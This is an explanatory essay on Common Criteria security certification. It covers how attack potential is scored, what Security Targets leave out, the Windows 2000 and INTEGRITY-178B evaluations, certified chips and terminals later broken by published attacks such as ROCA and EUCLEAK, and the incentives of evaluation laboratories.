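A high score on one factor can make up for low scores on all the others. Suppose a layman could break a product within a day, using standard equipment and unlimited access, but only with a secret known to a few of the developer's staff. The attack scores 11 points, all for knowledge, and the product passes at EAL3. Obtaining the secret is a real obstacle, but a single leak would remove it for every attacker and reduce the score to zero. An attack that takes six months of expert work, by comparison, stays difficult until someone publishes a shortcut.

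Evaluators normally rate attacks one at a time, but one weakness may make another easier to exploit. Common Criteria warns that several weaknesses with high individual ratings may deserve a lower rating together, but it gives no formula for combining the ratings and leaves the combined rating to the evaluator.

Finally, the table has no row for motivation, although the CEM defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. Common Criteria explains that motivation rarely yields a probability of attack and that the value of an asset is subjective. It leaves motivation mainly to the people who write Protection Profiles, who may know the setting well enough to judge how determined the attackers are. Without such a profile, an attack on the clinic server gets the same score whether the clinic treats heads of state or patients of no interest to outsiders.

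## Reading what a certificate leaves out

A product that passes the laboratory's tests gets a certificate, usually a single page. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system from Green Hills Software, lists the software version, the circuit board and processor, the assurance level, the laboratory, the Protection Profile and the number of the full report. The conditions under which the result holds are in the Security Target, the certification report and the user guidance, so a buyer who wants to rely on the certificate has to read those too.

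### An order of reading

A buyer can save time by starting with the checks that take a few minutes and may rule the product out.

| Step | Where to look | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and hardware | Certificate, introduction of the ST | Is this the exact release, patch level and hardware I would run? |
| 2. Boundary | Product description in the ST | Which of the functions I need are outside it? |
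| 3. Settings | Guidance documents named in the report | What must I turn off, and will my other systems still work? |
| 4. Assumptions and objectives for the surroundings | Security problem and objectives in the ST | Who at my site will make each of these true? |
| 5. Threats and attacker | ST, any claimed profile, grade of vulnerability analysis | Are the people I worry about in here, at their real strength? |
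| 6. Comments and appendices | Certification report | What did the certifiers interpret, or leave for me to do? |

The ST itself is also revised. RedSeal (2025) lists seven dated revisions of the ST for its RedSeal Server v10.5, from October 2024 to October 2025. The May 2025 revision reflected changes to the product's hardware and software, and the September one changed the claims about its interfaces. A buyer who got an early draft from a salesperson would read about a slightly different product.

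Listing the functions you plan to use before you open the ST makes it easier to notice any that fall outside the boundary. STs mostly describe what is inside the boundary and may cover the exclusions in a single sentence that is easy to miss.

Required settings can conflict with equipment the buyer already has. Suppose the guidance for the clinic records server permits only encrypted connections, and the clinic owns an old blood analyzer that cannot encrypt. The clinic must then replace the analyzer or run the server in a configuration that nobody evaluated.

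Assumptions are easier to judge when a named person is responsible for knowing whether each one holds. If the ST assumes a locked server room, someone at the clinic should know who holds the keys and whether the cleaners have a key, because the evaluators may have excluded attacks that the lock would prevent.

### The Windows 2000 evaluation

In October 2002, the US scheme certified Windows 2000 at EAL4, with an added requirement for systematic handling of flaws. Microsoft sponsored the evaluation, and a laboratory at Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) carried it out. SAIC had also prepared the security target (ST). The product conformed to the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the National Security Agency (NSA) based on class C2 of the Orange Book.

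The profile lists no threats. It derives its objectives from three policies: only authorized users may get in, they may see only what they need to know, and they are accountable for what they do. NSA describes the protection as suitable for a non-hostile, well-managed group of users and against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". It says the profile is not meant for determined attempts by hostile, well-funded attackers.

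Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) adds nine threats and three policies to those in the profile. One threat is an unauthorized user who gains access and acts as the administrator. But the document also keeps all seven of the profile's assumptions. The table compares the evaluated configuration with what the small clinic might have planned if it had wanted to run its records server on Windows 2000.

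| | Evaluated configuration | The clinic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Professional, Server or Advanced Server, with Service Pack 3 and one named hotfix | Server, with every later patch |
| Hardware | Eight named Compaq and Dell models | A computer it already owns |
| Services | No e-mail services, web-based applications, certificate authority or firewall | Staff open records through a web application on the server |
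| Network | Every connected system under the same management and the same security rules | Links to the Internet and to an outside testing laboratory |
| Users | Cooperative, in a benign environment | Thirty staff, one of them curious about a neighbor |
| Administrators | Competent, and never careless, negligent or hostile | A part-time contractor |

The clinic could match the certified hardware by buying one of the eight models. Holding back patches to match the certificate would be a bad idea, for reasons given in a later section. The services and the network are harder to match, because the clinic wants the server for its web application and outside connections.

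The condition on the network is also easy to overlook. It appears among the assumptions, but the ST's three objectives for the environment cover proper installation and operation, physical protection and the care of passwords, and don't mention other systems. A customer who read only the objectives would miss the condition that matters most.

The public documents also describe the users differently. In the ST, Microsoft expects authorized users to cooperate. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the scheme's own account of the evaluation, calls the environment "relatively benign" but says that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the controls. The two descriptions can perhaps be reconciled if users may try to get access they should not have but will not mount a serious attack, though a buyer would have to work that out alone.

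An appendix to the report records two decisions that affected the claim of conformance. The profile requires a product both to filter audit events before recording them and to support searching the records afterwards. Windows 2000 met only the search requirement. NIAP decided that the profile was meant to require only one of the two, and that the standard's format had no way to express "either/or". The profile also requires tests of the underlying machine. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that this did not apply because the hardware was inside the boundary, and NIAP agreed after considerable discussion. Both decisions are defensible, but a buyer who read "conformant" on the certificate and relied on the profile's text would expect a filter that the product did not have.

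Within these limits, the evaluation gave a company with a closed, centrally managed network independent evidence that logins, file permissions and audit records worked as specified. The laboratory ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations, including a domain controller (the server that manages accounts for a network) and a stand-alone workstation. It also ran the manual tests and wrote its own, partly for areas it thought Microsoft had covered poorly. NIAP attended team meetings, reviewed drafts and accepted the laboratory's conclusion that the tests together addressed all the security functions.

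### Shapiro's critique

The reply that people remembered was *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, by the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University. He argued that an assurance level means nothing without the requirements behind it. A program that reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4 and still be useless to someone who needs a black screen. He therefore preferred to write the result as "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's initials in front.

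Shapiro then restated the profile in plain English. Customers should not connect the system to the Internet, run e-mail on it or install software from a developer they don't fully trust, and they would have no protection from a hostile employee. The Internet and e-mail advice follows closely from the assumption about connected systems and the list of excluded services. The software advice rests on a looser reading. NSA wrote that the profile does not fully address malicious "system development" personnel, which most naturally means people who build the operating system, but Shapiro extended it to anyone whose program a customer installs. His point about employees fits the profile better than it fits NIAP's report, which allows for users who test the limits.

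Shapiro also criticized EAL4 itself, comparing it to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. The version of the standard then in force required evaluators at EAL4 to examine source code for a selected part of the security functions. Shapiro understated this when he wrote that evaluators inspect essentially none of the code, and Microsoft (2002) overstated it in a press release that credited SAIC with "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". NIAP's report describes Microsoft's tests as focused on the interfaces.

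The profile claims to suit a "moderate" level of risk. When a correspondent pointed this out, Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called the word unfortunate. He blamed a kind of grade inflation among Common Criteria specialists, who worried that people would think assurance was impossibly difficult.

He also conceded that the profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems, and he thought commercial Unix-based systems were no better in this respect, although they resisted penetration better. He had a stake in the matter, because he was building EROS, a research operating system that he expected to reach EAL7.

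He goes too far in concluding that a government certificate had *confirmed* the inadequacy of Windows. An evaluation against casual attackers doesn't show whether a product would withstand determined ones, so a buyer who faces determined attackers needs other evidence.

### What Microsoft and the scheme said

Microsoft (2002) announced the highest certification for the "broadest set of real world scenarios" that any operating system had yet achieved. This may have been a fair comparison with rival products, because the ST covers file encryption, directory services and encrypted network traffic as well as the basic functions of the profile. But "real world" was a generous description, because the evaluated system had no e-mail or web applications and communicated only with systems under the same management.

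NIAP was more careful. It found the laboratory's conclusions accurate and justified, set out the assumptions in a separate section of its report, and stated that the report was not an endorsement by any US agency. It never claimed that Windows 2000 was safe on the open Internet, and it described the limits in plain language on page 8.

Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that somebody linked to Shapiro's essay whenever the Common Criteria came up on the technology site Slashdot. He accepted that Shapiro had the general idea right but thought people misunderstood, and often overstated, what an EAL implies about a product's security. His view that the certificate was sound and its readers were at fault is partly true, but Microsoft's publicity had encouraged the misreading.

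### A kernel tested against strong attackers

NIAP completed a very different evaluation in 2008, for INTEGRITY-178B. INTEGRITY-178B is a separation kernel, a small operating system that divides one computer into partitions and controls how programs in different partitions can interact. An aircraft computer could use one to keep secret and unclassified data apart on the same processor.

NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) lists 15 threats. They include malicious programs that exploit errors in the design or code, programs that deprive others of memory or processing time, and covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information, such as varying the timing of an action. The developer's automated tests tracked which code they ran, so that every instruction and branch was subject to testing. NSA staff then attacked the product using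 the same kinds of tools as the laboratory and some of their own, and concluded that it resisted an attacker with high attack potential.

Control Global's *Green Hills Software's Integrity OS gets NIAP security certification* (2008) reproduces a press release in which Green Hills contrasted its operating system's resistance to "hostile and well-funded attackers" with rival certificates that covered only casual attempts to breach security.

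The boundary that made this possible was very narrow. The evaluated product was one software version on one model of circuit board with one type of processor. It had no file system, user logins or command line, and the evaluated configuration included no device drivers that run with the kernel's privileges. The board needed only electrical power from its bus, the connection to the rest of the machine. Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel Security Target* (2008) also assumes that the interface engineers use to load the software is physically protected, so the evaluation did not cover attackers who could reach it.

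Much of the product's security in use depends on people. A "system architect" writes a file that defines the partitions and what they may share. If the architect allows a secret partition to write into an unclassified one, the kernel permits it. The ST assumes that a properly trained, trusted person assigns programs to partitions, and that any program able to use a remaining covert channel is trustworthy enough for the data it handles.

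Even the assurance level has to be read with care. Green Hills announced "EAL 6+", and NIAP's 2011 certificate for a later version lists the same grade. But NIAP explained in its 2008 report that the product did not technically satisfy *any* EAL, because the profile had replaced many of the standard's assurance requirements with its own. The evaluation was probably harder than many that carry a plain EAL, but a buyer could not learn this from the grade.

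The clinic could not have used INTEGRITY-178B in place of Windows 2000, because storing and serving records also required a file system, logins, a database and network software, none of which the kernel's certificate covered. Microsoft's certificate covered most of an operating system against weak attackers, while Green Hills' covered a small core against strong ones.

### When a stated assumption helps the buyer

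Evaluations have good reason to rely on assumptions, since no laboratory can inspect every customer's building, staff and network. A product without a certificate depends on its surroundings just as much. A records server with no ST is equally exposed to a thief with a screwdriver, and its buyer has no document that mentions locking the room. On this argument, an assumption shows the customer what remains to be secured, without making the product any weaker.

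The argument works well for the locked room. The clinic can understand the condition, afford a lock and check that the door is locked, and the server is just as useful in a locked room.

The Windows 2000 certification assumes that administrators are not careless. An employer can hire well and train people, but can't guarantee that nobody will make a mistake. An assumption that administrators follow a written checklist and that a colleague reviews their changes would at least give the employer specific steps to take.

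The defence fails when a buyer cannot meet the condition without giving up what they bought the product to do. A bank might have kept a Windows 2000 network entirely under its own management, but a clinic that exchanges results with an outside laboratory could not. The certificate covers a different use from the clinic's, and stating the condition in an ST does not help the clinic secure the link.

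Sometimes a buyer is willing to meet a condition but lacks the information to do so. INTEGRITY-178B can reduce its covert channels to any desired capacity, but this slows the system somewhat. NIAP warned that the administrator's guide gives only an overview of this trade-off, and that customers who need specific numerical limits must do further analysis. Most of what they would need was in a report that Green Hills had prepared for the evaluators and did not normally give to customers. The company offered more detailed support under contract.

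Experts have struggled with such conditions too. NSA set up a team to advise engineers who wanted to build evaluated separation kernels into larger systems, and NSA's *IA Guidance Executive Summary* (2009) summarizes the team's advice on four typical uses. The team wrote guidance that engineers could adapt for three of them, but recommended redesigning the fourth system because no reasonable guidance would have protected it against the threat. Careful configuration around a strongly evaluated kernel could not make that system safe, though four uses are far too few to estimate how common such cases are.

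Reading the documents is a burden. The ST for Windows 2000 has 124 pages, according to sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, and the customer also needed the profile and three guidance documents. Other STs are shorter, such as Tutus Data's 49-page *Färist IEG* (2026), for a gateway that combines a firewall with encrypted connections. Even specialists may need help understanding the documents. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) is a full paper that explains what the requirements of the separation kernel profile were intended to mean and deals with errors found since its publication.

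The evidence on whether buyers read these documents is mostly anecdotal, and it is discouraging. In the 2002 discussion of Windows, the security specialist Adam Shostack remarked that people considered EAL4 products good enough for serious deployment. Shapiro agreed that businesses believed this but replied that attackers routinely broke into such systems. In Microsoft's press release, an analyst from the research firm Gartner recommended making certification a top criterion for *all* software purchases, even though the profile was meant for cooperative users on a closed network. According to Forum Systems, NIAP later complained that assurance levels gave a false sense of security, which also suggests that many buyers looked only at the grade. None of this measures how many customers opened an ST, or whether those who did chose differently.

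NSA retired the separation kernel profile in 2011. *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations*, published by NSA, attributes the decision to problems with maintenance, scale, cost and complexity on ordinary commercial platforms. A spokesman for SYSGO gave another reason in Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020). He said NIAP had concluded that, at high assurance levels, a product's security depends heavily on its surroundings, which an evaluation of the product alone cannot take into account. SYSGO competes with Green Hills, but his account fits what NSA did next. According to Aviation Today, the agency still considered separation kernels a sound design choice, but it stopped supporting the certification of operating systems in general and turned to the evidence for a whole system in its context.

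Green Hills disputes that the profile has lost its relevance. Its marketing director told the magazine that the company works closely with customers and supplies current security documentation for every program that needs the highest assurance. These customers build military aircraft and can write such support into a contract, but a clinic buying one server would have to rely on the public documents.

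## Certified products that were broken by listed threats

Even a buyer who checks every assumption must trust that the laboratory tested the product well. In the cases below, the documents covered the attack or something close to it, evaluators passed the product, and outside researchers later broke it.

### Payment terminals

In the 2000s, British shoppers paid by putting a card into a terminal and typing a PIN, which the terminal sent to the card's chip for checking. Banks had chosen a cheaper type of card that could not encrypt this exchange. The chip also sent the terminal a copy of the data on the card's magnetic strip. A criminal who recorded the PIN and the strip data could make a working magnetic-strip card and withdraw cash abroad.

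*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two payment terminals that had passed evaluations meant to prevent tapping. APACS, the banks' trade association, had issued a Protection Profile in 2003 that required terminals to resist the addition of "any PIN tapping device", either by detecting it with high probability or by responding automatically. A terminal could meet Visa's separate rules if, for example, planting a bug would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. Visa approved both terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, and the Ingenico also passed an evaluation against the APACS profile.

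The researchers bought the terminals online for under $20 each. They could record the unencrypted data using a paperclip on one model and a needle on the other, and with practice they could attach the tap in minutes. They repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for a BBC program, with the owner's consent, and the tamper detection did not react. They described the two models as among the most widely used in Britain but gave no count.

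The report on the Ingenico terminal is secret, so outsiders can't check what the evaluators examined, but the design of the terminals offers a clue. Both protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well, with sensors and hard resin, but left the line to the customer's card exposed. An industry insider told the researchers that the parts of a closely related product each met or exceeded best practice, but that the designers had no guidance on how each part fitted into the security of the whole.

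The testing was at fault, since the requirement was clear and the attack was cheap. A survey of terminal weaknesses, done mostly in 2005 with help from Ingenico's engineers, had already described attacks of this kind. Drimer and colleagues also blame the profile. They doubt that any small, cheap terminal could protect the card connection, so the laboratory may have faced an impossible requirement, in which case it should have failed the product.

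### "Evaluated" and "certified"

The researchers asked everyone involved how the Ingenico terminal had passed. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria certification in Britain, replied that the terminal had been "evaluated" but not "certified". Reports on certified products had to be public, and no certification body had reviewed the terminal's evaluation. APACS had itself approved the terminal, relying on a laboratory it refused to name.

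APACS denied that the evaluation was defective and kept the terminals in use. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. It also said it knew of no credible evaluation process that published its reports, although GCHQ had just described such a process.

The laboratory worked from a Common Criteria profile, but no certification body carried out the second check. The case is therefore good evidence that a laboratory can miss a listed threat, but weaker evidence against the full scheme. GCHQ's distinction between "evaluated" and "certified" was of little use to the public, because GCHQ objected only to false claims of certification. Anyone could call a product "Common Criteria evaluated". According to Drimer and colleagues, banks' expert witnesses had relied in a court case on a terminal being "certified".

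### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

RSA is a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. Its security depends on two large secret prime numbers, which are slow to generate on a smart card. The German chip maker Infineon therefore used a shortcut called Fast Prime, which built the primes according to a fixed pattern.

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reported that this pattern left far too few possible primes. For a 512-bit key, the library chose each prime from a pool of about 2<sup>99</sup> numbers instead of 2<sup>256</sup>. An attacker with only the public key could recover the private one. For the common 2,048-bit keys, this would take less than 100 years on a single processor core, and an attacker could divide the work among thousands of machines. *Breaking the Estonian ID* (Svenda, 2025) estimates 140 processor-years, compared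 with more than six quadrillion for a properly random key. Researchers call the flaw ROCA.

The evaluation covered the faulty library. A certification report from BSI (2017), the German certification body, lists the affected version as an optional part of a certified chip. The closest threat in the chip profile is T.RND, in which an attacker predicts the chip's random numbers. The match is imperfect because the random number generator worked properly and the flaw was in how the library used its output.

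Infineon writes in *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* that it began using Fast Prime around 2010 after thorough reviews, that BSI certified the function, and that nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. Nemec and colleagues add that Infineon supplied the library without its source code, even for certification. This may refer to card makers who build on the chip, since the chip's own evaluators need the source code at such high assurance levels.

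The researchers had no source code either. They found the pattern by studying the keys that the chips produced. According to Svenda, their project collected more than 60 million fresh key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 smart cards. A laboratory could have generated keys on the same chips and looked for the same irregularities.

The step that failed is harder to identify here than in the terminal case. Evaluators do not consider flaws in the algorithms themselves, so Fast Prime could have passed by doing what its specification required. The process lacked a mathematical review of that specification. Anyone who had the formula could have counted how many primes it allowed, although Infineon attributes the discovery of the flaw to newly developed methods, and breaking the longer keys did take new mathematics.

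Nemec and colleagues estimate that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. According to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' disclosure page, products certified at EAL5+ had contained it since at least 2012.

Estonia was among the countries hit hardest. The flaw affected about 800,000 identity cards in a country of 1.3 million people, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) by RIA, the state information system authority. Some services accepted no other form of digital identity, according to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*. The authorities suspended the cards' 760,000 digital certificates (electronic credentials, not Common Criteria certificates) and wrote a software update to avoid replacing every card. A month later, cardholders had updated about 330,000 cards.

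The Common Criteria documents could have helped Estonia learn sooner that its cards were vulnerable. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) recounts that an incident report went to all EU members in June 2017, but the report named two card products built on a different chip from Estonia's. Both chips used the same faulty library. The Estonian government learned that its cards were vulnerable only at the beginning of September, shortly before local elections with online voting. Someone who knew which library was at fault could have found the connection by searching the certification documents for its version number.

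### EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a weakness in another Infineon library that exactly matches a listed threat. The chip uses a new secret number for each signature, and one step of the calculation took slightly longer for some of these numbers than for others. An attacker with a probe near the chip can measure these differences and work out the permanent signing key. The chip profile lists this threat as T.Leak-Inherent, and one of the affected chip families conforms to that profile (BSI, 2025).

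Infineon had anticipated leaks at this point. The library disguised the secret number by multiplying it by a random value, but the value was small enough for Roche to find by trying the possibilities. Infineon fixed this by making the random value larger.

Roche estimates that the vulnerable code went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, all at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis. Later evaluators may have relied on earlier work instead of searching for this weakness again, since the certificates in Roche's list cover 19 chip models, some of which laboratories certified repeatedly. Even so, evaluators at these grades have the full source code, which Roche did not have.

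Published research may have reassured the evaluators. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that considered this type of calculation safe because nobody had yet shown an attack on it. Yet Roche noticed the varying times in recordings of the chip's signals, and found them surprising in such a sensitive operation. The vulnerability analysis therefore failed because the evaluators either missed the variation or noticed it and trusted the disguise. Their reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which.

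The attack took far more effort than the one on the payment terminals. Roche worked on it over two years, with long pauses, and practiced on a smart card with a similar chip that accepted keys Roche chose. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. An attacker also needs to open the victim's device and measure it for a few minutes, then spend up to a day on computation.

Under the general points table from the section on testing, the verdict could depend heavily on how evaluators count that time. Before time is counted, the attack scores 11 points: 6 for an expert, 4 for specialized equipment, 1 for easy access and 0 for public knowledge. Two months of work would add 7, making 18, and the chip would fail at both of the top grades. More than six months would add 19, making 30, and the chip would pass even at AVA_VAN.5. This is only an illustration, because chips fall under the stricter smart-card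 rules, but it suggests that evaluators could have known of a weakness like this one and still issued a pass.

Nobody has published a count of affected devices. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a security key for logging in to online accounts, and suspects that it works on every Infineon security chip that runs the library. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) confirms that a rival security key was vulnerable too. Electronic passports may be at risk in some countries, but a BSI spokesperson told heise online (*Yubikey cloning attack*) that German official documents do not use Infineon's chips together with its cryptographic library.

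EUCLEAK was at least the fourth published attack since 2019 that recovered signing keys from certified chips by measuring timing or electromagnetic signals. Janovsky and colleagues review the other three. TPM-Fail recovered keys from an STMicroelectronics chip, Minerva from an Athena smart card, and A Side Journey to Titan from an NXP chip in Google's security key.

In the Minerva case, the card used a certified library from Atmel. The library's Security Target accurately described both a secure set of functions and a faster set, including the faster set's lack of protection against power measurements. The card's developer probably used the fast set by mistake, and the card's evaluators apparently did not notice.

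### What vulnerability records show

We can't tell from individual cases how often certified products fail. To look for a broader pattern, Janovsky and colleagues, who created the certificate dataset mentioned in the first section, collected the records of 5,356 certificates. They matched the product names and versions with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. They checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct.

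They found at least one known flaw for 362 certificates, or about 7% of the total. The program could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, and just over half of those had a known flaw. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the failure rate for certified products in general, because most of them don't appear in the database under a recognizable name.

About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified. The most common types of flaw, such as memory errors and poor checking of input, were also common in open-source software.

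The study then tested whether products that underwent more demanding evaluations had fewer or milder flaws. In the table, −1 would mean that flaws always decrease as the requirement rises, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
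| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The assurance level had no detectable relationship with the number of flaws, but products with higher levels tended to have less severe ones. The correlations with severity were around −0.3, which is usually considered weak to moderate, though Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship strong.

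Even this modest result may have causes other than evaluation. High levels are more common for some types of product than for others, and a simple product may have milder flaws regardless of who examines it. The last row shows that vendors that commit to better procedures for handling flaws had slightly more flaws on record, perhaps because they report them more openly. The database includes only the flaws that people find and publish.

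The study counts a flaw anywhere in a product, even in a part that the Security Target excludes from the evaluation. For example, one certified network camera had a network connection that its documents assumed attackers could not reach. A flaw there would count against the camera even though the evaluators probably never tested it. The researchers justify counting such flaws by arguing that buyers expect the certificate to cover the whole product.

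Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of these correlations because that industry does not report flaws mainly through the public database. The program found only two distinct flaws for the cards, ROCA and Titan, on 23 certificates. Entries in the database can also be incomplete. The public record for EUCLEAK, reproduced in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), lists Yubico's products and adds only that other uses of the Infineon library "may also be affected".

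### The missing denominator

A defender of certification can reply that a few famous failures prove little unless we also know how many products resisted attack. Four broken chips out of 2,000 certified would be an excellent record if researchers had seriously attacked all 2,000, but a terrible one if they had attacked only five.

Some evidence suggests that certified chips are hard to break. Before EUCLEAK, Roche tried and failed to find a weakness in another part of the same signature calculation. The Titan researchers wrote that attacking a protected commercial chip directly, without inside knowledge, is usually very hard, so they too practiced on a similar product. Roche strongly advises people to keep using vulnerable devices rather than switch to a product without a secure chip. His advice is credible because he had just broken one of these devices, but it rests on expert judgment rather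 than measurement.

The small number of published attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because secrecy also deters researchers. According to Svenda, chip makers keep as much as possible proprietary, including design details and the ratings that laboratories give to attacks. As a result, an outsider may spend months working out details that evaluators can read from the start.

The sec-certs study cannot show whether certification makes products more secure, because it compares certified products only with one another. High-grade evaluation probably makes attacks on chips more expensive, but none of these studies measured by how much, or separated the effect of evaluation from that of careful engineering by companies whose customers demand it.

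A fair comparison would need certified and uncertified products of the same type and age. The same teams would have to attack both groups with equal time, money and access, ideally without knowing which products had certificates. One test could use the same chip with different cryptographic libraries, since Roche notes that large card makers usually write their own. The researchers would also have to decide in advance what to count, because EUCLEAK could count as one flaw, 19 chip models or about 80 evaluations.

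Such a comparison would still miss the weaknesses that evaluators find and developers fix before certification. Finding and fixing these weaknesses may be the main benefit of evaluation. Certification bodies already receive much of this information in confidential reports. Each year, they could publish how many exploitable weaknesses laboratories found in each type of product and how many of those weaknesses developers fixed, without identifying any product.

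## Choosing, paying and supervising the laboratory

The previous section described products that government-approved laboratories passed and researchers broke. How hard a laboratory looks for weaknesses depends on its skill and its incentives. Accreditors and certification bodies check the skill, but the incentives are a harder problem because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory.

### How a laboratory becomes entitled to evaluate

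A laboratory first needs accreditation, a formal finding by a national body that it is competent and follows the relevant standards. The main standard is ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing laboratories of every kind. Laboratories in the EU scheme, the EUCC, must also meet ISO/IEC 23532-1, which adds requirements for IT security evaluation (ENISA, 2024). Certification bodies have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

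The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described the American procedure for approving laboratories in *Information Assurance* (2006). A laboratory applies to an accreditation program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, pays a fee and submits its quality documents. Assessors visit the site, set a proficiency test and make the laboratory correct any deficiencies. The laboratory also carries out a first evaluation with a real vendor while NIAP, the US scheme, supervises. Once NIAP approves the laboratory, vendors can hire it, and the assessors return every year. GAO cautioned that accreditation means a laboratory has been found competent and does not guarantee any particular result.

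The certification body then monitors each evaluation. NIAP's reviewers, called validators, checked a laboratory's results in stages as it completed them. Training a validator took 12 to 24 months, and the program lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005. The number of products in evaluation grew from about 20 in fiscal year 2002 to 142 in February 2006. GAO worried about a backlog. Reviewers with too many products may also read each report less closely.

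### Authorization at the EU's "high" level

For certificates at the EUCC's "high" level, which starts at AVA_VAN.3, the European Commission's regulation requires the laboratory to be authorized by the national cybersecurity certification authority as well as accredited. The laboratory must show that it can judge resistance to state-of-the-art attacks by skilled, well-resourced attackers, and that it can protect confidential information. For specialized fields such as smart cards, it also needs the skills listed in the scheme's technical documents.

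The authority must at least conduct structured interviews and review one pilot evaluation. It then names the product categories and profiles the laboratory may handle, so being good at evaluating firewalls does not automatically qualify a laboratory to evaluate chips. The authorization cannot outlast the laboratory's accreditation, and the authority must withdraw the authorization if the laboratory stops meeting the conditions. Certification bodies go through a similar procedure.

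The authority also checks at least 4% of certificates each year, choosing them by risk. If it learns that a laboratory has broken the rules, it must identify which certificates may be affected and tell their holders. It may ask a different laboratory to repeat some of the work. The certification body then decides whether to keep or withdraw each certificate.

Countries check one another through peer assessment. At least every five years, a team of peers examines each certification body that issues "high" certificates, normally on site. If the assessment covers a specialized field, the team also visits the laboratory and interviews its evaluators about attack methods. ENISA publishes the outcome, including a negative opinion if the certification body fails to correct its faults in time.

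These checks depend on staff and on a shared reading of the rules. In ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), Christin Hartung-Kümmerling of the German agency BSI says its supervising authority has about 20 employees. She adds that countries differ slightly on what "prior approval" and "general delegation" mean, which will make it harder for them to assess one another. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) evaluated the EU's certification framework and found gaps in resources and expertise between larger and smaller member states.

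### The conflict of interest

The best-known criticism of these arrangements comes from Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor who helped found security economics, the study of how incentives cause security failures. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compares modern certification with a 1970 report to the US Department of Defense by a task force under Willis Ware. Ware's group wanted computer systems to be inspected by experts acting for the authority responsible for them. The Orange Book scheme worked much like this, with the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluating products itself.

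Under the Common Criteria, a commercial laboratory evaluates the product, and the vendor can look for one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge that a government body reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate and can revoke the license of a laboratory that keeps falling short. But in 2012 they knew of no license that had been revoked, and laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business as a result.

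Neither observation is conclusive, because certification bodies may correct poor work quietly, long before they would consider revoking a license, and a laboratory that has lost a contract has a motive to accuse its rivals of low standards. Still, a certification body has reasons to hesitate before revoking a license. GAO counted only ten approved laboratories in the United States in 2006, so losing one would have lengthened the wait for evaluations. Revocation would also cast doubt on every certificate based on the laboratory's work, including those the certification body itself had approved.

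A certification body's review is very important to this argument, and the payment terminals never had one. Murdoch and colleagues also ask how anyone could revoke a laboratory's license if its name is secret.

Vendors can also choose among countries, because members of the recognition arrangement accept one another's certificates. Applus+, a Spanish testing company, obtained authorization in two EU countries because the cost of a "high" certificate differs between them. It told ENISA that the state certification body in Spain issues the certificate for free, while in the Netherlands the vendor pays a private one. A vendor could also use this freedom to look for a lenient reviewer. Peer assessment is the main defense against this.

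Outsiders rarely hear of failed evaluations, though these could show which laboratories are strict. The EUCC regulation requires ENISA to publish every certificate with its report and current status, including any suspension or withdrawal, but does not require it to publish evaluations that a product failed or a vendor abandoned. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a laboratory passes nearly everything because its clients' products are good or because it is lenient.

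According to GAO, vendors could also avoid a failure by removing a security feature from the evaluation after the laboratory found a flaw in it. They then had to fix only the flaws in the remaining features. The certificate would be accurate, but the flawed feature might still be in the product.

### A certified safe with an uncertified door

Murdoch and colleagues argue that commercial pressure also affects which parts of a system are evaluated. Their example is the IBM 4758, a device that stored banks' cryptographic keys. It had passed the highest level of FIPS 140, a separate US standard for cryptographic equipment. Several layers of tamper-detecting mesh, hard resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected the device from being opened.

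The evaluation left out the IBM software that controlled what operators could do with the keys. That software was supposed to let a strong 112-bit key leave the device only when encrypted under another 112-bit key. But the device also supported older 56-bit keys, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility, a search that took two days in 2001.

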